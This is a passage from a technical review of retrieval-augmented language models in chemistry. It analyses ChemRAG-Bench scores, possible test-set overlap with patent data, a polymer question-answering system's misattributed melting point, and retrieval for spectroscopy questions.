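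| SciBench-Chem | 229 | Textbook calculations | Accuracy, within 5% |
| ChemBench4K | 800 | Reactions, names and structures, multiple choice | Accuracy |
| Mol-Instructions | 600 | Reactions, molecule design and descriptions, open-ended | Accuracy and similarity combined |

(ChemBench4K is unrelated to ChemBench, despite the name.)

The corpus has about 100 million snippets from six sources: PubChem, biomedical abstracts from PubMed, US patents, papers from Semantic Scholar, OpenStax textbooks and Wikipedia. The researchers compared five ways of searching it. One is a keyword search called BM25, and three use encoders. The fifth, reciprocal rank fusion, merges the other four rankings by giving each passage the score

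Σ 1 / (c + rank)

where c is a constant and the sum runs over the four rankings. A passage near the top of several lists therefore beats one that does well in only one of them.

In the main experiment, eight models answered every question twice, once from memory and once with the top five passages from the merged ranking. The average in this table gives each dataset equal weight, and the last two columns show where the changes came from:

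| Model | Average without retrieval | Average with retrieval | Change on Mol-Instructions | Mean change on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 24.36 | 30.66 | +17.1 | +2.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 30.24 | 37.65 | +21.3 | +2.8 |
| Mistral, 7B | 16.15 | 22.11 | +30.1 | −2.1 |
| ChemLLM, 7B | 21.90 | 19.14 | −3.2 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama, 8B | 24.42 | 24.56 | +4.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.58 | 37.99 | +16.8 | +5.6 |
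| GPT-4o | 41.96 | 50.74 | +24.4 | +3.6 |
| o1 | 49.95 | 58.13 | +13.5 | +6.4 |

Zhong and colleagues report an average relative gain of 17.4% from retrieval. The average score rose by about 5.3 points, and nearly three quarters of that rise came from Mol-Instructions. The same increase in points is also a larger relative gain for a model that starts with a low score. Mistral has the largest relative gain, at 36.9%, although retrieval lowered its score on three of the four datasets.

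With retrieval, GPT-4o's accuracy on general chemistry fell from 74.59% to 73.92%, a loss of two questions, and o1's fell from 85.81% to 85.48%, a loss of one. Zhong and colleagues suggest that large models have already learned this material in training. The smaller Llama model, which had learned less of it, rose from 42.90% to 52.15%.

On the three datasets that measure only accuracy, GPT-4o got about 620 of 1,332 questions wrong without retrieval and about 550 wrong with it, based on counts calculated from the published percentages. That is a net reduction of about one wrong answer in nine. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54% to 76% on choosing the starting materials for a product, but fell from 93% to 83% on predicting a reaction's product.

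Retrieval lowered the accuracy of ChemLLM, a model trained for chemistry, most on questions that ask for a numerical property of a molecule, from 60% to 15%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same task fell from 18% to 1%. The retrieved passages may have distracted these models or led them to answer in a different form.

#### Some of the errors are probably about format

Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 70B got none of 100 multiple-choice questions about starting materials right, and none of 100 about reaction products. Random guessing would do better, so the model most likely didn't give its answers in a form the scoring program could read. Zhong and colleagues describe this problem for DeepSeek-R1-Llama, which didn't follow the instructions and gave its answers in various forms.

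Without retrieval, o1 answered 5% of the questions about starting materials correctly, compared with 54% for GPT-4o, a generally weaker model. With retrieval, o1 answered 50% correctly. Some of that rise may come from the retrieved passages and some from the new prompt, which told the model to answer from the documents provided.

The prompts also told models to give only the answer. This puts ordinary models at a disadvantage on calculations because they can't write out their working, while o1 reasons before it answers. GPT-4o got about 10 of the 229 calculations right without retrieval and about 20 with it, while o1 got about 91 right without retrieval.

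### Why the average is not a hallucination rate

GPT-4o's average of 50.74 with retrieval doesn't mean that the other 49.26% of its answers were hallucinations. The score for Mol-Instructions combines several measures, some of which give credit for wrong answers. One checks only that a SMILES string describes a possible molecule. Others compare fingerprints, lists of the structural features that a molecule contains, using the Tanimoto similarity:

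similarity = features in both molecules / features in either molecule

Suppose the expected answer is aspirin and the model gives the amide from the first section, whose string ends in N instead of O. The answer scores 0 on exact match, but it gets full marks for being a valid string and partial credit for similarity, because the two molecules share many features.

The results for GPT-4o on designing a molecule from a description show how far apart these measures can be:

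| Measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the expected molecule | 1% | 14% |
| Valid SMILES | 93% | 96% |
| Similarity by Morgan fingerprint | 20.32 | 42.45 |

With retrieval, GPT-4o's molecules were much closer to the expected ones, but 86% still differed from them. Some of these may be acceptable because, as Zhong and colleagues note, one description can fit several molecules. So neither 14% nor 96% is the share of correct answers.

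ChemRAG-Bench also can't show how many claims are unsupported. Models that give only a letter, a number or a structure write no explanation to check, and nobody compared their answers with the retrieved passages. A correct answer from memory gets the same score as one from a document. The benchmark measures how useful retrieval is for chemistry tasks, and its results support conclusions about hallucination only when the error being studied is a wrong final answer.

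### The choice of corpus

Zhong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare the six sources. These are the results with the merged ranking:

| Corpus | General chemistry | Calculations | ChemBench4K | Mol-Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 9.66 | 30.50 | 29.00 |
| PubChem | 48.84 | 9.08 | 37.38 | 29.58 |
| PubMed | 48.18 | 8.98 | 37.13 | 25.70 |
| US patents | 49.17 | 10.70 | 43.38 | 56.68 |
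| Semantic Scholar | 44.55 | 8.91 | 39.13 | 31.76 |
| Textbooks | 52.48 | 11.55 | 37.25 | 29.35 |
| Wikipedia | 50.17 | 10.70 | 38.00 | 27.66 |
| All six | 52.81 | 8.80 | 44.50 | 45.83 |

Retrieving from patents alone nearly doubled the score on Mol-Instructions, while retrieving from any other single source left it within about three points of the baseline. Patents make up only 143,000 of the roughly 100 million snippets. When the researchers added the other five sources, the score dropped from 56.68 to 45.83, presumably because less useful passages took some of the five places in the prompt. A larger corpus can therefore cause retrieval failures even when it still contains the right document.

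Textbooks helped a little with general chemistry, as expected. On ChemBench4K, every source raised the score by at least 6.6 points, including a collection of about 5,500 textbook snippets and a database of biomedical abstracts. These sources probably don't all contain the answers to questions about reaction yields and solvents, so a change in how GPT-3.5 responds to the prompt seems a better explanation. A test with irrelevant passages, like the one described in the previous section, could separate this effect from the value of the evidence.

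### Were the test reactions in the patents?

Circumstantial evidence suggests that the search often found the exact reactions in the questions, which would make the gain from patents less impressive.

According to *InstructMol* (2023), the reaction-prediction questions in Mol-Instructions come from a dataset of US patents. The questions about reagents and starting materials come from USPTO_500_MT, a collection of patent reactions. Lu and Zhang (2022), who created that collection, list 143,535 entries for it on their page *Multi-task Reaction Predictions*. The patent corpus in ChemRAG-Bench is similar in size, with 143,000 snippets (144,000 rows in ChemRAG's dataset listing), and could easily be the same data as USPTO_500_MT.

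With patents as the only source, GPT-3.5 scored 56.17 on Mol-Instructions using keyword search and between 31.71 and 37.55 using the three encoders. Keyword search works best when the question and the document contain the same rare string, such as the SMILES of a reaction's product. It works badly for SMILES in ordinary chemistry text because authors usually write names instead.

If the records do overlap, then when someone asks how to make a compound, the search finds the record for that compound and the model copies the starting materials from it. This is useful to a chemist who wants a known procedure, but success on such questions is weak evidence of how well the system would do with an unpublished reaction.

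Matching sizes don't prove that the records are the same, and similar reactions could also help without containing the answer. GPT-4o predicted exactly the right product for only 26% of the open-ended reaction questions when it searched all six sources, so it was not looking up every answer. Zhong and colleagues don't mention removing test reactions from the corpus. Comparing the two sets of records would show whether they overlap, and repeating the test without any matches would show how much of the gain remains.

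*ChemInsight* (2026), by contrast, has a main set of 203 questions that require several steps of reasoning and are written so that a search engine won't find the answers. A system that does well on patent reactions could still do badly on these questions.

### The number of passages

Zhong and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with 1, 5, 10 and 15 passages. As the number of passages increased, scores on general chemistry and ChemBench4K rose and then fell. Scores on Mol-Instructions kept rising, but going from 5 passages to 15 added only 1.29 points. Scores on calculations fell and then rose.

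The paper's introduction describes this as a log-linear trend, which would mean that each doubling of the number of passages adds about the same amount to the score. Only the Mol-Instructions results come close to that pattern. The paper's later recommendation that five passages are enough in most cases fits the results better. That recommendation applies to GPT-3.5 and this corpus, and a newer model might make better use of more passages.

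### What newer studies add

ChemRAG-Bench tested models that are now well behind the best. The 2026 follow-ups don't repeat its full comparison using today's strongest models, but they show more clearly what kind of retrieval helps.

Chan, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *MolE-RAG*, used the same corpus to help six models predict properties of molecules, such as whether a compound can enter the brain. The newest model was GPT-5.4-nano, a small one. They scored yes-or-no predictions by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one. Guessing gives 50. These are the averages across the six models for three of the tasks:

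| Information in the prompt | Enters the brain | Inhibits the enzyme BACE | Toxic in clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The molecule's SMILES only | 55.8 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Text found by searching for the SMILES | 49.6 | 50.4 | 49.5 |
| Text found with names and keywords | 57.9 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Five random molecules with known labels | 59.7 | 55.8 | 54.3 |
| The five most similar molecules with known labels | 73.3 | 73.3 | 59.6 |

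Searching the literature for a SMILES string made the predictions worse. Adding names and keywords to the search reversed most of this decline but gave little benefit over using no text. Providing similar molecules with known labels helped far more.

The lookup objection applies less to this result than to the one with patents, because Chan and colleagues split the data by scaffold, the core framework of a molecule. The models therefore had to apply the retrieved examples to molecules with different cores. Specialised models that work directly on molecular structures were still often better. On clinical toxicity, the best language model with all the added information scored 63.3, compared with 90.4 for the best specialised model.

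Better search may also help with the original benchmark. In *UniK*, Desai, Sawarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a retrieval platform from their company, AIntropy AI, with Llama 3.1 70B. The platform combines several search methods and adds synonyms and key phrases to the documents. Replacing the original ChemRAG retrieval with this platform, while keeping the same model, raised accuracy from 26.3% to 58.6% on ChemBench4K and from 13.6% to 18.6% on calculations.

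Part of the first gain could come from answers that the scoring program could now read, since Llama got only 1% of the multiple-choice questions about reaction temperature right with the original retrieval. Desai and colleagues also label the results on Mol-Instructions "exact match", but the 53.2% they give for GPT-4o is its combined score from ChemRAG-Bench. They conclude that the model's reasoning is no longer the limiting factor. However, o1 scored 43.6% on calculations with the older retrieval system in their table, which suggests that reasoning still limits performance on those tasks.

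Agents that search repeatedly could do better than models that search once, because they can rephrase a query or try another source when the first results are poor. There is still little evidence of this in chemistry. PaperQA2's difficulty with factual questions shows that an agent also needs access to the right databases, and the multi-agent system's ChemBench scores were reported without a comparison that isolates the effect of searching. A useful test would give one of the strongest current models the same chemistry questions with no search, one search and repeated searches.

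Two other studies report that retrieval improved written answers. In *LLMs as Lab Engineers* (2026), retrieval and reasoning both significantly improved advice on troubleshooting laboratory instruments, which the researchers graded partly on correctness and the risk of misinformation. In *MetaboLLM* (2026), retrieval raised a small model's ROUGE-L score for descriptions of metabolites from 21.98 to 26.42. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording matches a reference text, so the higher score doesn't establish whether the descriptions contain fewer false claims.

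Retrieval also improved citations in a more recent model, GPT-5.5. With sources from *AskChem*, a search tool built on 2.4 million claims from 147,000 chemistry papers, all the DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) in the model's answers led to real records, compared with 88.3% without retrieval. This removes citations to nonexistent papers, but a working DOI can still lead to a paper that doesn't address the claim.

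## What remains wrong when polymer questions are answered from the literature?

A citation can also lead to a real paper about the wrong material. This is a particular risk with polymers, because one polymer often has several names and two different polymers can have almost the same name.

### Why a polymer's name is not enough

Polymers other than PLA, the example Gupta and colleagues use, also have several names. The bacterial polyester PHB also appears as P3HB, P(3HB), poly(3-hydroxybutyrate) and poly(3-hydroxybutyric acid). The related polymer P(4HB) also has trade names, including TephaFLEX for the polymer and MonoMax for a surgical suture made from it. A search that doesn't connect such names will miss relevant papers.

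A search that matches names too loosely can mix up different materials. The names P(3HB) and P(4HB) differ by one digit, which gives the position of the oxygen that links each unit to the next. In SMILES, with asterisks marking where the chain continues, the repeating units are `*OC(C)CC(=O)*` for P(3HB) and `*OCCCC(=O)*` for P(4HB). Both units have the formula C₄H₆O₂ and form the same ester links, so checking the formula and functional groups can't distinguish them. But P(3HB) is brittle and breaks after stretching by about 3%, while P(4HB) can stretch by about 1000%, according to a review by Utsunomia, Ren and Zinn (2020), *Poly(4-Hydroxybutyrate)*.

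Bacteria can also build both units into one chain, P(3HB-co-4HB), whose properties depend on the proportions. With 20–35% 4HB, the material stretches and springs back like rubber. *A New Wave of Industrialization of PHA Biopolyesters* describes a sample with 49% 4HB that had no detectable crystalline regions. So a melting point for "P(3HB-co-4HB)" is of little use without the percentage of 4HB.

Processing can change a polymer's properties even when the molecules are the same, so two papers can give very different values for poly(4-hydroxybutyrate), or P(4HB), and both be right. Keridou, del Valle and colleagues (2019), in *Isothermal Crystallization Kinetics of Poly(4-hydroxybutyrate) Biopolymer*, heated a commercial P(4HB) suture and found its main melting peak at 72 °C. After they melted the suture and let it crystallise again, the peak was at 58 °C. They also report that tensile strength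 can range from 50 to 800 MPa, and stretch at break from 1000% down to 90%, depending on how long and how well aligned the chains are.

### The Polymer Literature Scholar

In *An efficient AI-assisted approach for retrieving knowledge of polymer biodegradability* (2026), the journal version of their earlier preprint, Gupta, Mahmood and colleagues describe a question-answering system called the Polymer Literature Scholar. They used a keyword search to find about 11,000 candidate papers on polyhydroxyalkanoates, the family that includes P(3HB) and P(4HB), then screened the titles by hand and kept 1,028. They then read 21 of these papers and wrote 113 questions from them, which took about three weeks.

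The vector version of the system passes eight chunks of text to the model, while the graph version passes up to 300 triples. The graph version also has to deal with the naming problem explicitly. GPT-4o-mini extracted 390,864 triples from the papers. A small encoder turned the names in the triples into vectors, and software grouped names whose average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) was below 0.5. This produced 36,757 groups, each labelled with its most central name. The PHB group contains more than 880 variants, including "5 mg PHB".

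When a question arrives, the system looks for triples that contain its keywords or belong to a group with a similar name. It combines the two kinds of match:

hybrid score = 0.7 × (group match) + 0.3 × (keyword match)

Another model then reads the question together with each remaining triple and rates how well they fit:

final score = 0.7 × (fit) + 0.3 × (hybrid score)

The answering model receives the triples with the highest final scores.

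Gupta and colleagues tested both versions with the same 113 questions, first on the 21 papers alone and then on the full corpus. They measured recall by paragraph, and accuracy as the share of answers that an expert judged correct and complete.

| Search and answering model | Recall, 21 papers | Recall, 1,028 papers | Accuracy, 21 papers | Accuracy, 1,028 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, GPT-4o-mini | 0.973 | 0.717 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
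| Vector, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.973 | 0.717 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Graph, GPT-4o-mini | 0.982 | 0.938 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Graph, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.991 | 0.903 | 0.991 | 0.964 |

With the full corpus, vector retrieval lost more than a quarter of the expected paragraphs, but the answers hardly got worse.

#### Right answers without the expected paragraph

A vector recall of 0.717 means that the search found the expected paragraph for 81 of the 113 questions and missed it for 32. An accuracy of 0.960 falls between 108 and 109 right answers, so four or five were wrong. Even if all five wrong answers followed a miss, the system still answered at least 27 of those 32 questions correctly. The same calculation for each version gives:

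| Full corpus | Expected paragraph missed | Wrong answers | Right despite a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, either model | 32 | 4 or 5 | At least 27 |
| Graph, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 3 | At least 4 |
| Graph, Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 4 | At least 7 |

These totals don't show whether the remaining errors are retrieval failures or generation errors. If all five wrong vector answers followed a miss, the error rate was 16% after a miss and zero otherwise. If none did, it was zero after a miss and 6% otherwise. A better search would reduce these errors only in the first case. To find out which case is closer to the truth, someone would have to check whether each wrong answer followed a missed paragraph.

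Many of the right answers probably came from passages other than the expected ones. A thousand papers about one family of polymers repeat the same facts in their introductions, reviews and comparisons with earlier work. When the corpus grew from 21 papers to 1,028, new passages pushed some of the expected ones out of the top eight, and some of the new passages must have contained the same answer. The search may also have found a different paragraph from the right paper. Gupta and colleagues define recall by paper for this reason, but they report only recall by paragraph in their main results.

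The models may also have answered from memory. PHB is well studied, and its basic properties probably appeared many times in both models' training data. Gupta and colleagues say the answers after a miss were often "correct, literature-grounded responses". The accuracy score supports "correct", but it doesn't measure whether the passages support the answer. Asking the same 113 questions without passages would show how many the models could answer from memory.

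The gap in recall between graph and vector retrieval is also hard to interpret. The eight chunks contain about 33 of the original paragraphs on average, while 300 triples could come from as many as 300 different paragraphs. If a triple from the expected paragraph counts as a hit, graph retrieval has many more chances of a hit, though the triple may contain only a fragment of what the paragraph says. The two methods differ in accuracy by one or two questions out of 113, which could easily be chance.

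All the scores are probably better than they would be in ordinary use, for two reasons. The researchers developed and tuned both versions on the same 21 papers they used to write the questions. Every question also came from a paper in the corpus, so the accuracy figures don't show what the system does when the literature has no answer.

### A melting point about 100 degrees too high

One of the paper's sample answers contains an error that is easy to miss. Asked how the physical and thermal properties of P(3HB) and P(4HB) differ, and what this means for their uses, the vector version answers fluently and cites its passages, but it wrongly gives P(4HB) a melting point of about 164 °C and a glass transition temperature of 3 °C.

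| Property | Vector answer for P(4HB) | P(4HB), Keridou and colleagues | P(4HB), Utsunomia and colleagues | P(3HB), Utsunomia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting point | About 164 °C | 58–72 °C | 60 °C | 180 °C |
| Glass transition | 3 °C | −46.5 °C | −51 °C | 1 °C |
| Stretch at break | 100% | 90–1000% | 1000% | 3% |

Differences in processing can't explain the melting point. Keridou and colleagues also estimated that infinitely thick, perfect crystals of P(4HB) would melt at 79.9 °C, which is a theoretical upper limit for real samples. The stretch of 100% is more defensible, since a fibre with highly aligned chains can have such a value, but the answer doesn't mention fibres. The figure could equally be 1000% with a zero missing.

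Both temperatures are much closer to those of P(3HB) than P(4HB). In copolymers of the two, the glass transition temperature falls steadily as the share of 4HB rises, so a value of 3 °C suggests a material with very little 4HB or none. The model most likely took the values from a passage about P(3HB) or a copolymer rich in 3HB and attributed them to P(4HB).

The citation doesn't show whether the mistake came from the source or the model. The answer cites "6" for both temperatures, but that number refers to the sixth passage the search returned for this question, not the sixth entry in the paper's bibliography. The paper's main text doesn't say which article the passage came from. The passage could contain the mistake, in which case the answer would be faithful to its source and still false, as with the misprinted melting point of aspirin. The model could also have made the numbers up, but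 this is less likely because both values fit the same kind of material.

Gupta and colleagues preferred this answer. They wrote that vector retrieval "outperformed" graph retrieval on the question because it supplied quantitative thermal and mechanical data. The journal accepted the paper in June 2026 and has released an unedited manuscript, which contains the same answer and assessment as the February preprint.

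The answer is right that P(4HB) melts at a lower temperature and is more flexible, but it puts the difference in melting point at about 16 degrees, when it is closer to 120. It also recommends P(4HB) for biomedical devices. A reader who trusted the stated P(4HB) melting point of 164 °C might expect such a device to survive steam sterilisation, which commonly runs at 121 °C, but the polymer would melt.

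This example also raises doubts about the accuracy scores. Polymer researchers selected this answer for discussion and treated two wrong temperatures as a strength, so an expert marking 113 answers could have accepted similar mistakes. One example isn't enough to tell how often that happened, but checking every number in the answers against measurements of the same material would be.

### When the system declines to answer

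The graph version did not answer the same question. Its response contained three general remarks about PHB and a statement that it had insufficient information, because its triples had no specific details on the properties of P(3HB) and P(4HB). Gupta and colleagues describe the response as limited but "fully factual and free from hallucination".

The model was right to abstain given what it had received, but the corpus contained more relevant data. The vector version used the same papers and found a melting point of about 180 °C and a glass transition temperature of about 4 °C for P(3HB), both close to the values in the review. The abstention therefore resulted at least partly from a retrieval failure.

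Naming seems to have contributed. The graph answer describes PHB as "related to" P(3HB), although in ordinary usage they are the same polymer. The system had merged silver composites and chemically modified versions into PHB, yet the model didn't treat P(3HB) as another name for it. The grouping method is likely both to merge different materials and to separate names for the same one. It groups names with similar vectors, and numbers often have little effect on the vectors, so P(3HB) could end up closer to P(4HB) than to another name for the same polymer.

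Another example in the paper shows a partial abstention. Asked what PHB breaks down into in acid and in alkali, the graph version gave the products in alkali and said that its triples didn't specify those in acid. The vector version had a passage on acid and answered both parts, including that concentrated sulfuric acid gives about 90% crotonic acid. The graph answer correctly disclosed the gap, but a chemist would have to search again for the products in acid.

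An answer must be complete to be scored as accurate, so an expert would presumably mark the graph's abstention on P(4HB) as wrong, even though it was honest. The vector answer would pass if the expert didn't notice the temperatures.

#### One chemist's grades

A chemist also compared five systems on general questions, questions about one paper and questions that draw on several. Each answer could earn up to five points for content and five for citations. ChatGPT-5 with web search and the graph version with GPT-4o-mini did best, each averaging between nine and ten points in every category. The graph version with Llama scored slightly lower, and the vector version and Gemini with web search scored moderately.

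Gupta and colleagues report that the two versions of their own system routinely replied "I do not know" when the evidence was insufficient, while the commercial systems were more likely to speculate or give incomplete answers. Abstaining in such cases is useful in a research tool, but they don't report how often each system abstained or how many of the speculative answers were false. The commercial systems also searched the open web, so they may sometimes have had evidence that the 1,028 papers lacked. In those cases, it could have been appropriate for one system to abstain and another to answer.

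There are other reasons not to read much into small differences in the grades. Only one chemist assigned them, so there is no measure of agreement between graders. The chemist used the system's own interface, which displays the retrieved evidence, and so probably knew which system had produced each answer. Combining content and citations in one score can also hide a factual error, because an answer with excellent citations and one badly wrong melting point might lose only a point or two out of ten.

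The grades suggest that a small model with a carefully chosen corpus could compete with a much larger commercial system in this narrow field. Stronger models have since replaced those tested, so the comparison is weak evidence for which approach is better now.

### Retrieval compared with further training

Developers can also train a model on documents (fine-tuning) instead of retrieving them. In *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing* (2026), Sagor, Haghighi and colleagues compared the two approaches on questions about 3D printing. They collected more than 250 research articles, along with book chapters, process guidelines, technical standards and material datasheets. They then put 200 questions to three versions of a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters: unchanged, with retrieval, and fine-tuned on the collected text. Four experts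 judged the answers.

| Version compared with the unchanged model | Judged more accurate | Judged more relevant |
|---|---|---|
| With retrieval | 75.5% | 90.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 5.6% | 32.5% |

The paper calls some of these figures accuracy rates, but they can only be shares of comparisons won. The unchanged model has an "accuracy" of 24.5% against retrieval and 94.4% against fine-tuning, although its answers were presumably the same in both comparisons. An answer that contains a false claim can still win if the other answer is worse.

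In a separate rating, the experts found accurate and relevant information in 72.4% of the answers with retrieval and some degree of inconsistency in the other 27.6%. Because the rating combines accuracy with relevance, the 27.6% is not a rate of factual errors. Sagor and colleagues also list factuality, meaning the absence of hallucinations, as a criterion, but they don't report a separate result for it or say whether the retrieved passages contained the information needed for the flawed answers.

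The poor result for fine-tuning is probably specific to the training method used. The model was trained on raw text without questions and answers, and the experts found only 31.8% of its responses understandable. A model that can't answer clearly will score lower on accuracy, whatever it has learned about 3D printing.

### What models know about polymers without retrieval

Mohanty, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had more success with fine-tuning in *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks*. Their dataset, PolyBench, has more than 125,000 question-and-answer pairs for training and over 2,300 test questions about polymers that don't appear in the training set. The models receive no retrieved documents. The tasks range from reading a structure and explaining concepts to predicting properties and designing a polymer that meets several conditions.

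| Task and measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Phi-4 (14B), fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, model judge's score from 1 to 7 | 5.00 | 5.80 | 6.38 | 6.00 |
| Structure, exact counts | 60% | 47% | 60% | 80% |
| Ranking polymers by property, Kendall's tau (a rank correlation; 1 is a perfect order) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Design, similarity to the target (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
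| Design, valid SMILES | 11% | 29% | 58% | 66% |

The large commercial models did well on concepts and ranking without any documents, so it is more plausible that some of the Scholar's right answers after a miss came from memory. However, PolyBench didn't test the two models that the Scholar used.

Predictions of individual property values were less dependable than the rankings might suggest. Sonnet 4.6's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the true values but were off by 20.5 on average. When properties vary widely across polymers, a model can predict the overall pattern very well and still get a particular value badly wrong, which matters to a chemist who asks for one melting point.

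The models did worst at design, but the low rates of valid SMILES may partly reflect the format of their answers. Without fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote valid strings 68% of the time, more often than GPT-5.4. GPT-4o's rate was 11% here, compared with 93% when it designed small molecules in ChemRAG-Bench. Polymer notation is less common, and a scoring program may reject a reasonable structure if the model marks the ends of the repeating unit in an unexpected way. The fine-tuned models were trained on the same kinds of question, so they have an advantage in format as well as knowledge.

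In Mohanty and colleagues' results for conceptual questions, GPT-5.4 has the highest score from the model judge among the three commercial models (6.38) but the lowest ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap (0.17, compared with 0.27 for each of the others). This is a clear exception to their claim that the two measures consistently show the same trends.

The researchers also examined why the fine-tuned Phi-4 model failed on complex questions by splitting the questions into simpler parts. The model could often answer the parts individually, but its reasoning on the full question left out necessary steps. Even when the prompt included the parts and their correct answers, the model didn't reliably combine them into a solution that met every condition. Retrieval supplies facts in much the same way, so better search may leave many of the errors in answers to design questions.

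## What remains wrong when spectroscopy questions are answered with retrieval?

The hard part of spectroscopy is also combining known facts. Chemists use spectroscopy to learn about a sample from how it interacts with light, radio waves or other radiation. The instrument records a spectrum, a graph whose peaks depend on the atoms and bonds in the sample.

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) is chemists' main tool for working out a molecule's structure. In a proton NMR spectrum, the position of a peak depends on the surroundings of the hydrogen atoms that produce it, and its area depends on how many there are. Neighbouring hydrogens split the peak into several smaller ones. Aspirin has a single peak near 2.3 parts per million (the usual unit of position), produced by the three hydrogens of its CH₃ group. Salicylic acid, the starting material for aspirin, has no CH₃ group, so it lacks that peak.

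A chemist who retrieves a passage giving the expected position of a peak still has to examine the spectrum of their own sample to see whether the peak is there. Identifying an unknown compound is harder, because the chemist needs a structure that accounts for every peak. If nobody has published the compound, there is no passage describing it to retrieve.

How much retrieval can help therefore depends on the kind of question:

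| Task | Example | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method | Which kind of spectroscopy can predict how sweet an apple is? | In published papers |
| Querying stored measurements | When was the carbon in a battery electrode most disordered? | In a database of peaks, with papers to explain the result |
| Inferring a structure | Which molecule produced this spectrum? | Only in the spectrum, if the compound is new |

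### Choosing a method

In *Enhancing Spectral Knowledge Interrogation*, Liang, Xie and colleagues (2024) built a question-answering system on SDAAP, a dataset of 4,461 papers that combine spectroscopy with machine learning. ChatGPT labelled each paper with what the researchers measured, the kind of spectroscopy they used and how they processed their data. It took most labels from the abstracts, and people then corrected the labels.

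The system answers a question in three steps:

1. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters picks out the object of study, the kind of spectroscopy and the type of question.
2. A search compares these terms with the papers' labels by cosine similarity. Its vectors are based on word counts, with more weight for rare words.
3. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters writes an answer from the five best matches.

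Each step can introduce errors. The first model identified the right kind of spectroscopy 88.2% of the time. The search had an accuracy of 82.8%, compared with 80.0% for BM25 keyword search, but this measures only whether it found papers that match the search terms, so a matching paper that lacks the answer would still count as a success. One sample question asks why the octopus population is more uniform in the Atlantic than in the Mediterranean, which the labels don't cover. In such cases the system uses the paper's abstract, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge may not contain the necessary information.

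GPT-4 rated the final answers 4.2 on average, apparently out of 5, compared with 2.8 for ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. This gap doesn't measure the effect of retrieval, because the researchers had fine-tuned their model, but not ChatGPT, on answers that three people with a background in spectroscopy had edited to sound like professional writing. They also don't say whether ChatGPT received the retrieved text. When a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters wrote the answers instead, the rating fell to 3.5, a drop half as large as the gap between the best version and ChatGPT.

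Nobody counted the unsupported claims in the answers. The other scores measure similarity to a reference text, and Liang and colleagues note that one of these scores stays high even when an answer names the wrong kind of spectroscopy.

#### An answer without its numbers

The paper prints one example in full. It is based on a study near Barrow, Alaska, that used remote sensing to estimate the thickness of the active layer, the ground above the permafrost that thaws each summer. The question is which metric the researchers used to evaluate their model and how reliable it is. In the supplied text, the R² is 0.76, meaning the model explains 76% of the variation in thickness, and the typical error is 64.4 cm.

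Neither number appears in the answer, although the prompt told the model to take its answer from the supplied text:

| Claim in the answer | True? | Backed by the supplied text? |
|---|---|---|
| The metric was R² | Yes | Yes |
| R² is common in regression analysis | Yes | No |
| Its reliability depends on the context and the data | Yes | No |
| Higher values generally mean a better fit | Yes | No |

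By this count, the faithfulness score is 1/4 and there are no factual errors. The main problem, which neither result captures, is that the answer would fit almost any study that reports an R², so a reader learns nothing about how well the model worked in Alaska.

The supplied error is probably wrong as well. If R² is 0.76, the typical error should be about 0.49 (√(1 − 0.76)) times the standard deviation of the measured thicknesses. An error of 64.4 cm would require a standard deviation of about 131 cm, but the active layer around Barrow is only a few tens of centimetres thick. An error of 4.4 cm would require one of about 9 cm, which is plausible. The original paper most likely gave the error as "±4.4 cm", and software turned the plus-minus sign into a 6 when converting the paper to text.

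The supplied text nevertheless describes the model's performance as "relatively reliable". An answer that included the numbers would have been more faithful to that text but would also have contained a factual error, like the answer that repeated aspirin's misprinted melting point.

### Querying stored measurements

Some questions require a calculation on measured data before anyone can explain the result. *SpectraQuery* (Vangara, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) combined a database of Raman spectra with a search of 50 documents about batteries. In Raman spectroscopy, a laser illuminates a sample, and small changes in the colour of the scattered light show how the sample's bonds vibrate. The 102,600 spectra came from scanning a grid of 900 points on a lithium-ion battery electrode 114 times during charging and discharging.

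A typical question is when the D/G ratio was highest and what this implies about disorder in the carbon. D and G are two carbon peaks, and a ratio above 1 usually indicates significant disorder. GPT-4 turns the question into an SQL query for the database and a separate search phrase for the documents. A language model then writes an answer from the retrieved rows and passages.

Other software, not the language model, interprets the spectra. Before anyone asks a question, it fits the peaks, assigns each one to one of eight families and discards any with a confidence below 0.98. This is probably more reliable than asking a language model to read 102,600 spectra, but it can hide errors. One test question is where a certain metal–oxygen peak disappears entirely and which failure mechanism this corresponds to. The database has no row for an absent peak or a discarded one. A noisy measurement could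 therefore look like damage to the electrode, and the answer could explain that damage with a real citation.

#### Faulty queries and supported answers

GPT-5 graded the queries for 30 test questions. A fully correct query scored 1, one that met only part of the question scored 0.5, and a failed one 0. In three rounds of grading, the reported shares of fully correct queries were 80.0%, 78.3% and 78.3%.

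These figures are probably average scores, because 78.3% of 30 queries is 23.5, which is not a whole number. An average of 78.3% is possible with anywhere from 17 to 23 fully correct queries. Common mistakes included a missing condition, a reversed inequality and a wrong link between two tables. A query with a reversed inequality still returns real measurements, so its output may look correct.

GPT-5 also checked whether the query results and the retrieved passages supported each answer:

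| Passages supplied | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83.3% |
| 10 | 93.3% |
| 15 | 96.7% |

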